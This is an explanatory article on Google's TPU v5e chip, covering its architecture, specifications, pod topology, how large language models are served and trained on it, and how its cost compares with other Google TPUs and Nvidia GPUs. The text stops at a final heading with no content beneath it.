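# Google's TPU v5e AI chip: design, use and cost

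## What the TPU v5e is and what its specifications mean

The TPU v5e is a chip for neural-network arithmetic that Google designed and has rented out through its cloud service since August 2023. TPU stands for Tensor Processing Unit, Google's name for its family of such chips. Running a neural network consists mostly of a long series of matrix multiplications. The inputs make up one matrix, the network's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) make up another, and their product becomes the input to the next layer. TPUs multiply matrices very fast but do little else. Google Cloud's *TPU architecture* notes that they cannot run a word processor, and they need an ordinary server, called the host, to feed them data.

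Google sells the TPU v5e as a low-cost chip for both training and inference. In training, the network processes a batch of examples, software measures how far the outputs are from the right ones, and a backward pass through the layers works out a small correction to every parameter. A large job repeats this for weeks. Inference, or serving, runs the finished model for users. It skips the backward pass, and delay matters more than total output because users are waiting for answers. Norman Jouppi, one of the architects of the TPU, recalled in *Architectures for the AI Era* (2025) that the first TPU, a project of late 2013, did only inference.

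### How the chip multiplies

The chip does most of its arithmetic in four matrix-multiply units, or MXUs. Each MXU is a grid of 128 by 128 small circuits, or cells, in an arrangement called a systolic array. The chip first loads a block of parameters into the grid, one to a cell. Input numbers then enter from the side and move one cell further with each clock tick. Every cell multiplies the passing input by its own parameter, adds the running total from the cell above, and sends the new total to the cell below.

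Suppose a column has only two cells, which hold the parameters 3 and 5 and receive the inputs 2 and 4. The top cell computes 2 × 3 = 6 and sends 6 down. The bottom cell computes 4 × 5 = 20, adds the 6, and outputs 26, which is one entry of the product matrix. A real MXU has 128 columns side by side, each with 128 cells.

A systolic array saves energy because intermediate results don't go back to memory. A conventional processor fetches its operands for every calculation and stores the result afterwards, and according to Jouppi this fetching, storing and control uses most of the energy of a matrix multiplication. He estimates that a systolic array of 256 by 256 cells cuts the overhead per operation by more than a factor of ten. However, the grid's size is fixed. *How to Think About TPUs*, a chapter of the Google DeepMind engineers' online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, explains that a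 matrix with sides shorter than 128 leaves part of the grid without useful work.

### Where it stands among Google's chips

Google builds TPUs in two sizes. *Life-Cycle Emissions of AI Hardware* (Schneider, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a study by Google engineers, calls the small ones "versatile" and the large ones "powerful". The small line runs from the TPU v4i of 2020 through the v5e to the v6e, which Google markets as Trillium. The large line runs from the v4 to the v5p. The v5e's direct predecessor is therefore the v4i, an inference chip with a peak speed of 138 trillion operations per second and 8 GiB of memory. The v5e has a 43% higher peak speed and twice the memory. In its cost comparisons, however, Google compares the v5e with the v4, a bigger chip with a different purpose.

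Google announced on 29 August 2023 that the v5e was "now available in preview", meaning that customers had to request access (Vahdat and Lohmeyer, *Expanding our AI-optimized infrastructure portfolio*, 2023). It was generally available by 8 November 2023, when Google described it that way in a press release (Google Cloud, *Google Announces Expansion of AI Partnership with Anthropic*, 2023). Some otherwise good sources give the wrong date. Patel and Kostovic's *TPUv5e* (2023), published by the chip-industry newsletter SemiAnalysis three days after the preview announcement, opens by saying that Google had announced general availability. That date is about two months too early. The "GA" (general availability) in the title of Google's August post refers to the A3, a machine with Nvidia GPUs.

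The v5p followed in December 2023. Vahdat and Lohmeyer, in *Enabling next-generation AI workloads*, introduced it as Google's most powerful TPU and described the v5e as the "most cost-efficient". Trillium became generally available in December 2024. Its successor, Ironwood, is two generations newer than the v5e and became generally available on 31 March 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Cloud TPU release notes*.

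### The specifications

The table follows four pages of Google Cloud's documentation, *TPU v5e*, *TPU v4*, *TPU v5p* and *TPU v6e*. The sources already named and Google's technical paper on the v4 chip, *TPU v4* (Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues, 2023), fill a few gaps. A TFLOP here is a trillion floating-point operations per second, and a TOP is a trillion integer operations per second. The bf16 format stores a number in 16 bits, and int8 uses 8. HBM is the high-bandwidth memory beside the chip, which holds the model. ICI, the inter-chip interconnect, is the set of direct links between TPUs.

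| | v5e | v4 | v5p | v6e (Trillium) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In production since | 2023 | 2020 | 2023 | 2024 |
| Cores per chip | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Peak speed, bf16 | 197 TFLOPs | 275 TFLOPs | 459 TFLOPs | 918 TFLOPs |
| Peak speed, int8 | 393 TOPs | 275 TOPs | 918 TOPs | 1,836 TOPs |
| HBM capacity | 16 GB | 32 GiB | 95 GiB | 32 GB |
| HBM bandwidth | 800 GB/s | 1,200 GB/s | 2,765 GB/s | 1,600 GB/s |
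| ICI ports | 4 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| ICI bandwidth, both directions | 400 GB/s | 600 GB/s | 1,200 GB/s | 800 GB/s |
| Largest pod | 256 chips | 4,096 chips | 8,960 chips | 256 chips |
| Pod layout | 2D torus | 3D torus | 3D torus | 2D torus |

The peak speed follows from the size of the grid. One MXU has 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells, and each cell does a multiplication and an addition per clock cycle, so four MXUs do 131,072 operations per cycle. To reach 197 trillion operations per second, the clock has to run at 197 trillion ÷ 131,072, or about 1.5 GHz, which is the rate How To Scale Your Model gives. The same calculation works for the v4, where eight MXUs and 275 TFLOPs imply 1,049 MHz, and Jouppi and colleagues list 1,050. For Trillium it gives an implausible 3.5 GHz, so Google's published count of two MXUs probably doesn't fully explain that chip's speed.

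The chip would reach 197 TFLOPs only if every cell of every MXU did useful work on every cycle, which no real job achieves.

Whether the v5e has a higher peak speed than the v4 depends on the number format the model uses. In bf16, the v5e reaches 72% of the v4's peak speed. In int8, its peak is 43% higher than the v4's, because the v5e runs int8 at twice its bf16 rate while the v4 runs both formats at the same rate.

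Memory is the tighter limit. A parameter takes two bytes in bf16 and one in int8, so 16 GB holds at most 8 billion parameters in bf16 or 16 billion in int8, with no room left for the data the model is processing. The bandwidth figure is rounded. Patel and Kostovic list the memory as HBM2E at 3,200 million transfers per second, which gives 819 GB/s, and Schneider and colleagues report the same number.

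The ratio of the v5e's arithmetic speed to its memory bandwidth is about 240 operations for every byte the chip reads. If a calculation does fewer, the MXUs are idle part of the time and memory bandwidth alone limits the speed. How To Scale Your Model gives the example of an int8 parameter matrix of 16,384 by 4,096 on a single v5e. The chip has to multiply the matrix by more than 271 rows of input at once before arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. With ten rows, it could use only a small fraction of its 393 TOPs. The ratio is about 230 for the v4, near 170 for the v5p and above 550 for Trillium. Trillium's is higher than the v5e's because Google more than quadrupled the arithmetic speed but only doubled the memory bandwidth.

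### The pod and its slices

A pod is the largest group of chips that ICI links join directly. A v5e pod holds 256 chips in a 16 by 16 square. With 16 GB and 197 TFLOPs per chip, the pod has 4.1 TB of memory and provides about 50 PFLOPs (a PFLOP is a thousand TFLOPs). In int8 it reaches 100 quadrillion operations per second, the "100 petaOps" in the launch announcement.

Each chip has four ports, one for each neighbour in the square. Chips on an edge connect to the opposite edge, so every row and column forms a ring, a layout called a two-dimensional torus. These wraparound links cut the greatest distance between two chips in the same row from 15 steps to 8. Data for a chip that isn't a neighbour still has to pass through the chips in between. GPU clusters usually connect chips through switches, which makes every pair equally close but costs more to wire.

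Google counts the pod's network bandwidth in several ways, which matters when comparing it with another vendor's. Each chip has four links, and each link carries 50 GB/s each way, so counting both directions gives the 400 GB/s in the table. Counting only what the chips send gives 200 GB/s per chip and 51.2 TB/s for all 256, which Google lists as the pod's all-reduce bandwidth (an all-reduce is the step in which chips add up their partial results and all receive the sum). That is 410 Tb/s in bits, which Google rounded to "more than 400 Tb/s" in its launch announcement. In practice the links may deliver somewhat less. Anantharaman (2023), in *Google Cloud demonstrates the world's largest distributed training job*, put the ICI bandwidth of a 199-pod cluster at 73,400 Tb/s, or 45 GB/s per link each way.

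The most discouraging specification is the bisection bandwidth, the rate at which one half of the pod can send data to the other. Each of the square's 16 rows is a ring, so a cut down the middle breaks each row in two places. That severs 32 links of 50 GB/s each, which gives the 1.6 TB/s in Google's documentation. Divided among the 128 chips on one side, this is 12.5 GB/s per chip for traffic to the other half, compared with 200 GB/s for traffic to its neighbours. The v5e is therefore well suited to work in which chips send data mostly to their neighbours, but not to work in which every chip sends data to every other chip. A v4 slice of 256 chips, arranged 4 by 8 by 8, has 64 links across its middle and so twice the bisection bandwidth.

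Customers rarely need a whole pod. They rent a slice, the part of a pod that one job uses. Google offers slices of 1 to 256 chips in eight shapes: 1×1, 2×2, 2×4, 4×4, 4×8, 8×8, 8×16 and 16×16. One host server carries eight chips, so the three smallest shapes fit in one machine. Google provisions these three for ordinary serving. Its list of training slices starts at 16 chips.

Only an axis with the full 16 chips has wraparound links, so an 8×16 slice has rings in one direction and an 8×8 slice has none. How To Scale Your Model estimates that losing the wraparound typically doubles the time of most communication. A job moved from a full pod to an 8×8 slice, which has a quarter of the chips, can therefore run at less than a quarter of the speed.

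ICI links connect at most 256 chips, which make up one pod. Google's Multislice software can join pods into one training job, but data between pods has to travel over the data center network. Each host has two 100 Gb/s connections to that network, for a total of 6.4 Tb/s across a pod's 32 hosts. The ICI links inside the pod carry 64 times as much.

### What SemiAnalysis adds, and what Google has measured

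Google has published fewer physical details of the v5e than of the v4. Within days of the launch, Patel and Kostovic estimated that the v5e's die, the piece of silicon itself, measures about 325 mm², and that an H100, then Nvidia's leading data center GPU, draws about five times as much power as a v5e. Google has not published the die size, and even Schneider and colleagues mark it as undisclosed in their table. For the v4, they give only an upper bound of 600 mm².

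Their explanation for the small die is plausible. Small dies have fewer flaws, and Google has to discard a TPU that has one. A GPU manufacturer can often switch off the defective units and sell the chip as a lesser model, but a TPU has only a few very large units and Google sells no lesser models.

Patel and Kostovic also report that the v5e has one core per chip, where the larger v5 has two, and no optical switches inside the pod. Google's documentation and the DeepMind textbook confirm both points. In a v4 pod, switches made of tiny movable mirrors redirect light between blocks of 64 chips, which lets Google rewire the pod for each job and route around broken machines. The v5e's wiring is fixed. Patel and Kostovic's view that this saves a lot of money looks overstated, because Jouppi and colleagues put the v4's entire optical system, fibres included, at under 5% of the machine's capital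 cost. Fixed wiring also makes large jobs harder to place, since a 256-chip job on the v5e needs one complete pod with every chip working, while on a v4 it can use any four free blocks, wherever they are.

Schneider and colleagues measured the power consumption of Google's whole TPU fleet and found a mean of 66 W per v5e chip, against 164 W for the v4. That mean includes idle hours, so it cannot confirm the ratio to the H100, which concerns chips at work. It also excludes the host. A complete machine with eight v5e chips drew 1,171 W on average, and the chips accounted for less than half of that. Counting everything, the smaller v5e used 2.16 kWh for every 10¹⁸ operations and the v4 used 1.93, so the v5e needed about 12% more energy for the same amount of arithmetic.

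Those two figures also give a rough idea of how much of the peak Google's own jobs use. At 146 W per chip, including the host, and 2.16 kWh per 10¹⁸ operations, the average v5e was doing around 20 trillion operations per second, a tenth of its peak of 197 trillion. The v4 managed about a sixth of its peak. Idle time and serving work that waits on memory lower both averages, and a well-tuned training job uses far more of the peak.

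## How large models are served and trained on the TPU v5e

A large language model doesn't fit in the 16 GB of memory on a single v5e, so both serving and training split the model over many chips. When serving, the chips spend most of their time reading memory. Training uses the arithmetic units much better, but it becomes harder when a job needs more than the 256 chips of one pod.

### Serving a 70-billion-parameter model

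A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each new token, the chips need all of the model's weights (the parameters in its matrices). They also need the keys and values, which are intermediate results that the attention layers computed for each earlier token of the conversation. The server stores these in memory, in the KV cache, to avoid recomputing them.

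*Serving LLaMA 3-70B on TPUs*, a chapter of *How To Scale Your Model* (Austin, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), calculates how much memory is needed to serve Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. In int8 its weights take 70 GB. Each of its 80 layers stores eight keys and eight values per token, each 128 numbers long. At one byte per number, the cache takes 2 × 8 × 128 × 80 bytes, or about 160 kB, per token. A conversation of 8,192 tokens needs 1.3 GB of cache, and 32 of them need 42 GB.

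The weights and caches together take up 112 GB, which is exactly the memory of seven chips, but the smallest slice that can hold them has eight. That leaves little room for other overhead, so according to the chapter, the operator may have to use 16 chips or serve fewer conversations.

In each step, the server produces one token for each of the 32 conversations, and the chips have to read all 112 GB. Eight chips together read about 6.5 TB/s, so a step takes at least 17 ms. That gives about 1,880 tokens per second, or 235 per chip. This is a ceiling because it assumes the memory always runs at full bandwidth and nothing else takes any time. With 16 chips and the same 32 conversations, the step time would fall to 8.5 ms and the output per chip would stay the same.

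### Why 240 requests at once

The arithmetic units are mostly idle in this example. Once a chip has read a weight, it can use it for every conversation in the batch, with one multiplication and one addition for each. The v5e can do about 240 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, so it can do about 480 in the time it takes to read a two-byte bf16 weight. At two operations per conversation, arithmetic takes longer than reading the weights only when the batch has more than about 240 conversations.

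Storing the weights in int8 halves the amount of data the chip has to read for them and lowers the threshold to 120 if the chip still calculates in bf16. If it calculates in int8 too, arithmetic runs twice as fast and the threshold returns to 240. Austin and colleagues describe int8 weights with bf16 arithmetic as a common choice, because rounding the stored weights usually does less harm than calculating in int8.

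However, the threshold applies only to the weights. Each conversation has its own KV cache, so a bigger batch doesn't reduce the time spent reading the cache per conversation. At 8,192 tokens, reading one conversation's cache takes 1.6 ms of a chip's time per step, while the multiplications for that conversation take 0.7 ms, so reading memory is the main limit at this length, however large the batch. Long conversations also make a batch of 240 hard to fit. At 32,768 tokens each, the caches alone take 1.3 TB, and the server would need 86 chips to hold everything.

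This makes the smallest possible slice a poor choice for throughput. On eight chips, the int8 weights leave 58 GB for caches, enough for about 43 conversations of 8,192 tokens. (The chapter's table lists 68 GB and 52 conversations because of an arithmetic error.) On 16 chips, they leave 186 GB, enough for about 140 conversations, because the added chips don't hold a second copy of the weights. This raises the maximum output per chip by about half.

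Splitting the model further has diminishing returns, since the chips must exchange partial results in every layer. Austin and colleagues estimate that ICI becomes the bottleneck beyond about 16 chips if the batch is large enough to keep the arithmetic units busy. With smaller batches, adding chips beyond that point can still help. For a batch of 64 on 32 chips, they estimate that one matrix multiplication needs 18 µs to read memory and 11 µs for communication, so memory is still the limit and the extra chips shorten the delay. Google's serving guide, *Serve open models using Hex-LLM premium container on Cloud TPU*, uses 16 chips for the similar Llama 3.1 70B in bf16. That is the smallest slice that can hold the model's 140 GB of weights, and it spans two host machines.

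The figure of 235 tokens per second also excludes prefill, the stage in which the server processes the user's prompt before generating an answer. All the prompt's tokens go through the model together, so each weight is used for thousands of tokens and arithmetic limits the speed. Austin and colleagues estimate that prefill takes 0.91 seconds for a prompt of 8,192 tokens on 16 chips running at 40% of their peak. If answers average 512 tokens, a service that runs the two stages on separate servers needs about three prefill servers for each server that generates text.

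### What Google measured

*High-Performance Llama 2 Training and Inference with PyTorch/XLA on Cloud TPUs*, a 2023 PyTorch blog post by Google engineers, reports a best measured throughput of 42 tokens per second per chip for the older Llama 2 70B. At that rate, 16 chips produced 672 tokens per second for a batch of 32, which gives the time per step in the table.

| | Calculated ceiling | Google's measurement |
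|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 3 70B | Llama 2 70B |
| Chips | 8 | 16 |
| Conversations in the batch | 32 | 32 |
| Length of each | 8,192 tokens | up to 2,048 tokens |
| Weights | int8 | int8 |
| Time per step | 17 ms | 48 ms |
| Tokens per second per chip | 235 | 42 |

The differences in setup explain almost none of the gap. Google's sequences were a quarter as long, which would make the cache smaller. But Google quantized only the weights, so the cache was presumably in bf16, which doubled its size. It doubled again because Llama 2 70B has only eight sets of keys and values per layer, and the engineers had to duplicate them to give each of the 16 chips one. The total is again about 112 GB, and the ceiling for Google's setup is again roughly 230 tokens per second per chip, of which Google reached less than a fifth.

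The post mentions some causes of the lost time but doesn't break it down. Quantized weights add computation, and communication between the chips takes time. The software also had to stop and check whether every answer was complete, which added milliseconds per token until the engineers reduced the check to every tenth token. Google did not look for the chip's upper limit and expected larger slices to do better. The 42 is therefore a result for one software stack in 2023, not the speed of the chip. The 235 is also a poor figure for a buyer to plan with, because Austin and colleagues guess that real servers reach about half of a similar estimate in the same chapter.

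Two other figures in the post are easy to misread. The advertised delay of 17 ms per token for the 70B model matches the number in the calculation above, but it is the best result from a separate latency test, not the delay at 42 tokens per second. Google measured the advertised 53% training utilization on the v4, not the v5e.

### Training within a pod

Training suits the v5e better than text generation does. A training batch contains thousands of tokens per chip, all available at once, so the chip does a lot of arithmetic for each weight it reads. The usual measure of training efficiency is model FLOPs utilization (MFU), which is the number of operations the model needs per token, multiplied by the tokens processed per second and divided by the chips' peak speed. Each token requires about six operations per parameter, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass, plus a smaller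 number for attention.

MaxText, Google's open-source program for training language models, reached a model FLOPs utilization (MFU) of 66.86% with a 32-billion-parameter model on one v5e pod, or 132 of each chip's 197 TFLOPs. With models of 16, 64 and 128 billion parameters, it reached between 56% and 61%.

The pod's chips share one copy of the model. For most of these runs, Google used fully sharded data parallelism, in which each chip permanently stores a small piece of every weight matrix. Shortly before a layer runs, the chips collect the pieces of that layer's matrices from one another over ICI. Each chip uses the assembled matrices on its own part of the batch and then discards them. For the 128-billion-parameter model, Google also used tensor parallelism, in which chips keep different parts of a matrix and exchange intermediate results instead of weights.

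A training job has to store more than the weights. Anantharaman counts three four-byte numbers for each parameter, or 1.5 TB for the largest of the four models, which fits in the pod's 4.1 TB of memory. At that rate, a model with about 340 billion parameters would fill the pod, leaving no room for the data passing through it.

### Training across pods with Multislice

Until August 2023, customers could train on only one slice at a time, which for the v4 meant at most 3,072 chips. Google Cloud then introduced Multislice in preview and made it generally available in November. In its simplest form, Multislice uses data parallelism between pods. Each pod holds a complete copy of the model, split over its chips, and receives its own share of the training batch. It runs the forward and backward passes independently and computes a gradient for each parameter, which is the correction based on its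 share of the data.

The pods then average their gradients. According to Google Cloud's *Cloud TPU Multislice Overview*, each chip passes its data to its host, which sends it over the data center network (DCN) to the other slices. Every pod applies the same averaged gradients, so all copies of the model are identical again when the next step begins. The XLA compiler generates the code for this exchange, so developers don't have to write it. It also schedules the communication to overlap with the arithmetic as far as it can.

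Tensor parallelism has to exchange data in every layer, so Google advises against using it between slices. Data parallelism suits the network between slices better, because averaging gradients takes one large exchange per step, which can run in the background.

To hide the gradient exchange, the batch must be large enough to keep the pods computing until the transfer finishes. A model with 32 billion parameters has 64 GB of gradients in bf16. Pods usually average them in two stages, one that adds up the parts and one that distributes the sums, so each pod sends about 128 GB. At the pod's 6.4 Tb/s, or 800 GB/s, the transfer takes 0.16 s. In that time, a pod running at 60% MFU processes about 25,000 tokens, so 199 pods need a combined batch of about 5 million tokens.

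That estimate is optimistic, because gradients only become available during the backward pass, which accounts for two thirds of the work. If the transfer has to fit within the backward pass, each pod needs a batch of about 38,000 tokens, and the 199 pods together need 7.5 million. The model's size makes no difference, because doubling the parameters doubles both the traffic and the arithmetic. *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, another chapter of the DeepMind textbook, gives the general rule that the batch per pod must exceed the chip's arithmetic speed divided by its share of the DCN bandwidth. For a v5e at peak speed this is 63,000 tokens, and for a v5p about 71,000.

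Google Cloud's documentation is more cautious. It allows for up to twice as much traffic per parameter with more than two slices, and recommends a wide margin because the network can briefly drop packets. For the v4, it recommends 350,000 tokens per pod with two pods and 700,000 with many. The v5e needs fewer because it has almost three times as much network bandwidth relative to its arithmetic speed. The same rule gives a v5e job with many pods a minimum of 126,000 tokens per pod, before any margin.

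A larger batch makes the gradient less noisy, but beyond some point the noise is so low that extra tokens in a step add little. Meta's paper on Llama 3.1 405B, which Jordan quotes in a guide to distributed training, reports an initial batch of 4 million tokens, later doubled to 8 million. At 38,000 tokens per pod, those batches would occupy about 105 and 210 v5e pods. A run on 199 pods is therefore close to the limit of what plain data parallelism can use efficiently, even for a very large model.

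### The run on 50,944 chips

In November 2023 Google tested Multislice on 199 v5e pods with 50,944 chips. The cluster had a theoretical peak of 10 exaFLOPs in bf16 (an exaFLOP is a million TFLOPs) and twice that in int8. Google trained the four MaxText models on 1 to 160 pods, and then ran jobs on the whole cluster. MaxText's published table goes up to 32 pods:

| Pods | Chips | 16B MFU | 32B MFU | 64B MFU | 128B MFU |
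|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | 61.1% | 66.9% | 59.9% | 56.1% |
| 8 | 2,048 | 58.3% | 63.7% | 55.0% | 52.9% |
| 32 | 8,192 | 54.7% | 60.4% | 50.2% | 46.3% |

Thirty-two pods did the work of about 29 with the 32-billion-parameter model and of 26 with the 128-billion-parameter model. The traffic calculation doesn't explain why larger models would lose more efficiency, but they take up more memory, which probably left room for fewer tokens per pod.

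On all 199 pods, Anantharaman reports 5.32 exa-operations per second in int8. That is about 104 trillion operations per second per chip, or 27% of the int8 peak. This percentage isn't directly comparable with the 66.86% figure, which has a different denominator. Some shortfall from the int8 peak was inevitable, because Google's quantization library made training steps only 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast, far from double. In plain bf16 on 32 pods, the 32-billion model had already reached 119 TFLOPs per chip and the 128-billion model 91. Anantharaman doesn't specify which model produced the int8 result, so it's unclear whether 104 is disappointing.

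From 64 pods upward, reading data from Cloud Storage slowed Google's training job because so many hosts requested it at once. Google fixed this by letting only some of the hosts load data.

Loading checkpoints was a bigger problem. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the training state, from which a job restarts after a failure. By default, every pod loaded its own copy from storage. For the 128-billion-parameter model, this meant reading 1.5 TB 199 times, about 300 TB in all, over a 1 Tb/s connection. A restart would have left the whole cluster idle for 40 minutes, wasting about 34,000 chip-hours. Google changed the software so that one pod reads the checkpoint and broadcasts it to the others over the DCN. In principle, the read takes 12 seconds and the broadcast 4, which is 150 times faster. MaxText still has this option in 2026, but it is off by default.

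Google also had to rewrite part of the XLA runtime because transfers between chips and hosts grew in proportion to the number of slices. Start-up time still rose almost linearly with the number of chips, and Anantharaman lists this as future work.

The run measured speed and did not produce a finished model. Google coordinated 50,944 chips on one job and kept them reasonably busy, but the run did not establish whether such a job could continue for weeks without trouble, or whether a model would learn well from the batches that 199 pods need.

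Google described the run as the largest publicly disclosed training job for a language model by number of chips, as of November 2023. That claim is now three years old, and TPU fleets have since become far larger. SemiAnalysis reports that Anthropic alone has committed to more than a million TPUs, although a fleet of that size doesn't prove that any single job has used more than the 50,944 chips in Google's run. The number of chips is also a poor measure of computing power, since about 11,000 Trillium chips have the same peak bf16 speed as Google's whole 2023 cluster.

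### Multislice now

Google still recommends Multislice for very large jobs. A current tutorial, *Multislice and elastic training on TPUs using Ray Train on GKE*, advertises "near-linear scaling up to tens of thousands of TPU chips" and uses Trillium as its example. MaxText's v5e results only loosely support this, because the four models had lost 10% to 18% of their utilization by 8,192 chips. Trillium hasn't relaxed the constraint on batch size either, because Google Cloud lists 25.6 Tb/s of DCN bandwidth for a Trillium pod, four times that of a v5e pod, while its arithmetic is 4.7 times as fast.

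The Multislice documentation limits a job to 256 slices, all of the same shape, and recommends starting with plain data parallelism. It adds that a job small enough for one slice may run best on one, although several small slices are often easier to obtain. One example wrongly lists about 230 TFLOPs as the expected result of a test on two v5e slices, which is more than the chip's peak of 197 and presumably dates from a v4 version of the page.

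Failure handling is now largely automatic. OpenXLA's *Megascale XLA* describes a monitoring system, on by default in every Multislice job, that detects hangs and helps remove faulty chips and network cards. When a slice fails, Google's software replaces it and restarts all the others, and a properly configured job resumes from its last checkpoint. If no replacement slice is available, training stops, even if every other slice is healthy.

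## What the TPU v5e costs and whether the savings are real

A v5e chip cost $1.20 an hour on demand in April 2026, $0.84 with a one-year commitment and $0.54 with a three-year commitment, according to Google Cloud's *Cloud Tensor Processing Units (TPUs)*. Google charges more in some regions. The v4 price in the table, from Vahdat and Lohmeyer, dates from late 2023. The last two rows show each chip's peak speed and memory bandwidth divided by its on-demand price.

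| | v4 | v5e | v5p | Trillium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On demand, per chip-hour | $3.22 | $1.20 | $4.20 | $2.70 |
| One-year commitment | not listed | $0.84 | $2.94 | $1.89 |
| Three-year commitment | not listed | $0.54 | $1.89 | $1.22 |
| Peak bf16 TFLOPs per dollar | 85 | 164 | 109 | 340 |
| Memory bandwidth (GB/s) per dollar | 373 | 667 | 658 | 593 |

With a commitment, the customer pays for every hour, used or not. The three-year price is 45% of the on-demand price, so it saves money only if the customer needs the chips more than 45% of the time.

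Google also sells v5e time through a scheduler. With flex-start, customers queue for chips and can keep them for up to seven days. In calendar mode, they reserve chips for 1 to 90 days. In September 2026, Google Cloud's *Dynamic Workload Scheduler pricing* listed $0.60 for flex-start and $0.84 for calendar mode, so flex-start cost only 11% more than a three-year commitment. Google had scheduled both prices to change in November. On Google Kubernetes Engine, Google's service for managing clusters, flex-start offers the v5e in only one zone, according to Google Cloud's *About GPU, TPU, and H4D consumption with flex-start provisioning mode*.

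Google still rents out the v5e but no longer promotes it. In October 2026, Google Cloud's *TPU regions and zones* listed it in four American zones and one Dutch zone. By November, Google Cloud had dropped it from its main product page, *Tensor Processing Units*. Compute Engine, Google's general service for renting machines, now handles TPUs directly, but Google lists only the v5p, Trillium and Ironwood there.

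In September 2026 the v5e was not on Google Cloud's list of Compute Engine features due for retirement. When Google retired the old Nvidia P4 and T4 GPUs, it gave customers a year's notice. A three-year commitment signed today would run until the end of 2029, when the v5e will be six years old.

### What a token costs

Google measured 42 tokens per second per chip for Llama 2 70B in 2023, or 151,200 tokens an hour. At that speed, 1,000 tokens cost $0.0036 at the three-year price and about $0.008 on demand. The table shows the cost per million tokens at that speed, at the calculated maximum speed for Llama 3 70B, and at half that maximum, which is roughly what to expect of a real server according to the DeepMind textbook.

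| Tokens per second per chip | At $0.54 an hour | At $1.20 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 42 (measured) | $3.57 | $7.94 |
| 118 (half the ceiling) | $1.28 | $2.84 |
| 235 (ceiling) | $0.64 | $1.42 |

The software affects the cost more than the type of contract does. The three-year commitment cuts the cost by 55%, while going from Google's 2023 result to half the ceiling cuts it by 64%.

The two calculated rows leave out prefill. In the textbook's example, which has three prefill servers for each server that generates text, including prefill roughly quadruples the cost of each generated token. All the figures also assume the server is full around the clock. Halving the number of conversations in each batch almost doubles the cost per token, as long as reading the weights takes up most of the time.

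Training is much cheaper per token because it keeps the arithmetic units busy. MaxText reached 132 TFLOPs per chip with a 32-billion-parameter model, which works out to about 690 training tokens per second on each v5e. With no failures or idle time, training on a trillion tokens would take one pod a little over two months and cost about $490,000 on demand or $220,000 at the three-year price.

### The comparison with the v4

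When Google announced the v5e in August 2023, it promised that, per dollar, the chip would deliver up to 2 times the v4's training performance and up to 2.5 times its inference performance, according to Futurum Group's *Google Cloud's TPU v5e Accelerates the AI Compute War*. Google later raised these figures to 2.3 and 2.7, based on MLPerf 3.1, a set of standard tests run by the industry consortium MLCommons.

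AIPressRoom's *Cloud TPU v5e is generally available*, a repost of Google's announcement, explains how Google calculated the training figure. It divided each chip's throughput by its on-demand price, $1.20 for the v5e and $3.22 for the v4. The v4's price is 2.68 times as high, so a v5e that did exactly the same work as a v4 would already get a score of 2.68. Dividing Google's claims by 2.68 gives the work per chip:

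| Google's claim | Performance per dollar, v4 = 1 | Work per chip, v4 = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning language models | up to 1.9 | 0.71 |
| Training, at launch | up to 2.0 | 0.75 |
| Training, MLPerf 3.1 | 2.3 | 0.86 |
| Inference, at launch | up to 2.5 | 0.93 |
| Inference, MLPerf 3.1 | 2.7 | 1.01 |

The v5e does not do noticeably more work than the v4 in any of these comparisons. The saving came from the price, which Google sets for both chips. If Google had cut the v4's price to $1.40 an hour, the v5e would have had no cost advantage in MLPerf training.

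The figures for work per chip are plausible. In fine-tuning, the v5e did 0.71 times as much work as the v4, almost exactly the ratio of their peak bf16 speeds (0.72). The higher MLPerf training figure could come from int8 arithmetic. Google's quantization library speeds up training steps by 1.2 to 1.4 times, and a 1.2-times speedup would raise the ratio from 0.72 to 0.86. *Powering cost-efficient AI inference at scale with Cloud TPU v5e on GKE* (Porter and Wu, 2023) describes an inference test of GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, on four chips with int8 weights. The result is a poor guide to serving large models because GPT-J is less than a tenth the size of Llama 2 70B and its int8 weights would fit on a single v5e.

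MLCommons verified the v5e's training speed, but not the claim that it delivers 2.3 times the v4's training performance per dollar. The v5e's throughput comes from an official MLPerf submission, while the v4's comes from Google's internal runs. Vahdat and Lohmeyer call the v4 results "unverified" in a footnote to their post, where they also note that performance per dollar is not an MLPerf metric.

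Google also advertises an "up to 1.7x speedup" over the v4, in the same sentence as its claim of up to 2.5 times the inference performance per dollar. At list prices, a v5e 1.7 times as fast as the v4 would do 4.6 times the work per dollar, so the two maximums must come from different measurements.

The saving was real for customers, but the v4 was an unusually easy chip to beat. Vahdat and Lohmeyer report that the v5p trains large language models 2.8 times as fast as the v4, which works out to 2.15 times the work per dollar at list prices. By Google's numbers, the v5e was therefore only 7% cheaper than the v5p for training, although it has 50% more peak speed per dollar. Many customers would pay 7% more for the v5p, which has six times the memory and a pod 35 times as large.

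### AssemblyAI's test

AssemblyAI, which sells speech recognition, compared the v5e with Nvidia GPUs on Google Cloud. *AssemblyAI leverages Google Cloud TPU v5e for leading price-performance* (Donato and Ehrenberg, 2023) reports that the v5e did 2.7 times as much work per dollar as a G2 machine, which has Nvidia's L4, and 4.2 times as much as an A2 machine, which has the older A100. Google quoted the result as "up to 4x" in its announcement.

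The test used Conformer-2, AssemblyAI's speech model with 2 billion parameters. The engineers compiled it for each of the three chips with JAX and XLA, chose the largest batch that fitted in memory, and ran the same audio through each chip. They then calculated the cost of transcribing 100,000 hours of audio at list prices. The test is realistic for AssemblyAI, which handles over 25 million requests a day and cares more about total cost than delay.

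The test is less useful for judging GPUs in general. XLA is Google's compiler, and a company that had settled on Nvidia would probably use Nvidia's own tuned software. The 4.2 figure is also suspiciously high. In September 2026 an A2 machine with one GPU cost 3.3 to 4 times as much as a v5e chip on flex-start. If the ratio was similar in 2023, the v5e must have transcribed audio at least as fast as the A100, even though the A100's peak bf16 speed is about 1.6 times as high. The GPU probably ran well below its potential. The test also didn't include the H100. Its model had 2 billion parameters and fit on one v5e, so the test didn't involve the communication between chips that large models need.

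### SemiAnalysis's case for a small chip

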